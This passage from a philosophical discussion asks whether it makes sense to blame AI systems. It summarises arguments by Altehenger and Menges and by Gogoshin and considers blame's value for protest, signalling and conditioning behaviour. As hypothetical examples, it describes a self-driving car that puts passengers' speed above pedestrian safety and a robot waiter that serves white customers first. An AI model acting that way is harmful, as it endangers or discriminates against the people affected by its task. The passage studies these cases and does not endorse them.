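If people can have good reasons to blame someone who doesn't deserve it, perhaps they can also have reasons to blame a machine, whether or not machines can be blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems that act on goals, though other considerations may outweigh it. They do not appeal to retribution, because they don't think making the guilty suffer is good in itself and they doubt that blame could harm present systems.

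Altehenger and Menges use the example of a self-driving car that prioritises getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Blame could change the car's behaviour if engineers reprogrammed it in response, or if the car itself learned from the complaints. But blame might be useful even if the car never changed. Pedestrians can insist that their safety matters by protesting, and they can improve their own moral judgement by discussing what is wrong with the car's priorities. Altehenger and Menges point out that people still condemn dead slaveholders, who cannot answer or reform.

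Blame can also signal what the blamer stands for. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a diner who objects shows the other customers that she supports them. Altehenger and Menges, following Scanlon, add that people use blame to adjust their relationships. Altehenger and Menges both think this partly applies to machines too.

Most of these benefits do not require anyone to blame the machine itself. Pedestrians could protest just as well against the company that set the car's priorities, and the company can apologise and pay compensation. Blaming the car might even help the company by distracting people from what its managers did. The comparison with slaveholders is also imperfect, because slaveholders could once have understood the complaint. The case for blaming the machine is strongest when it can learn from blame, but people correct many things without blaming them, such as spam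 filters.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that this difference is smaller than it looks, because blame mostly conditions human behaviour too. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment attaches an unpleasant consequence to breaking promises, which works as long as the man dislikes disapproval. It does not teach him why breaking the promise was wrong, since he already knew he should keep his promises. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of blame require people to behave well reliably, not to do so for moral reasons. A robot that reliably followed moral rules could then count as a responsible member of the moral community.

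If Gogoshin is right, blame also achieves less than Vargas and McGeer hope, since it cannot directly make people more responsive to moral reasons. But someone can know a reason without taking it seriously. The daughter knew that the bus driver might lose his savings. If he tells her that he had planned to use them to visit his son in Australia and has now cancelled the trip, she may understand for the first time what she took from him. People also care why someone behaves well. If the daughter told the next customer the truth only because she dreaded being shouted at, the bus driver would have reason to doubt that she understood his complaint.
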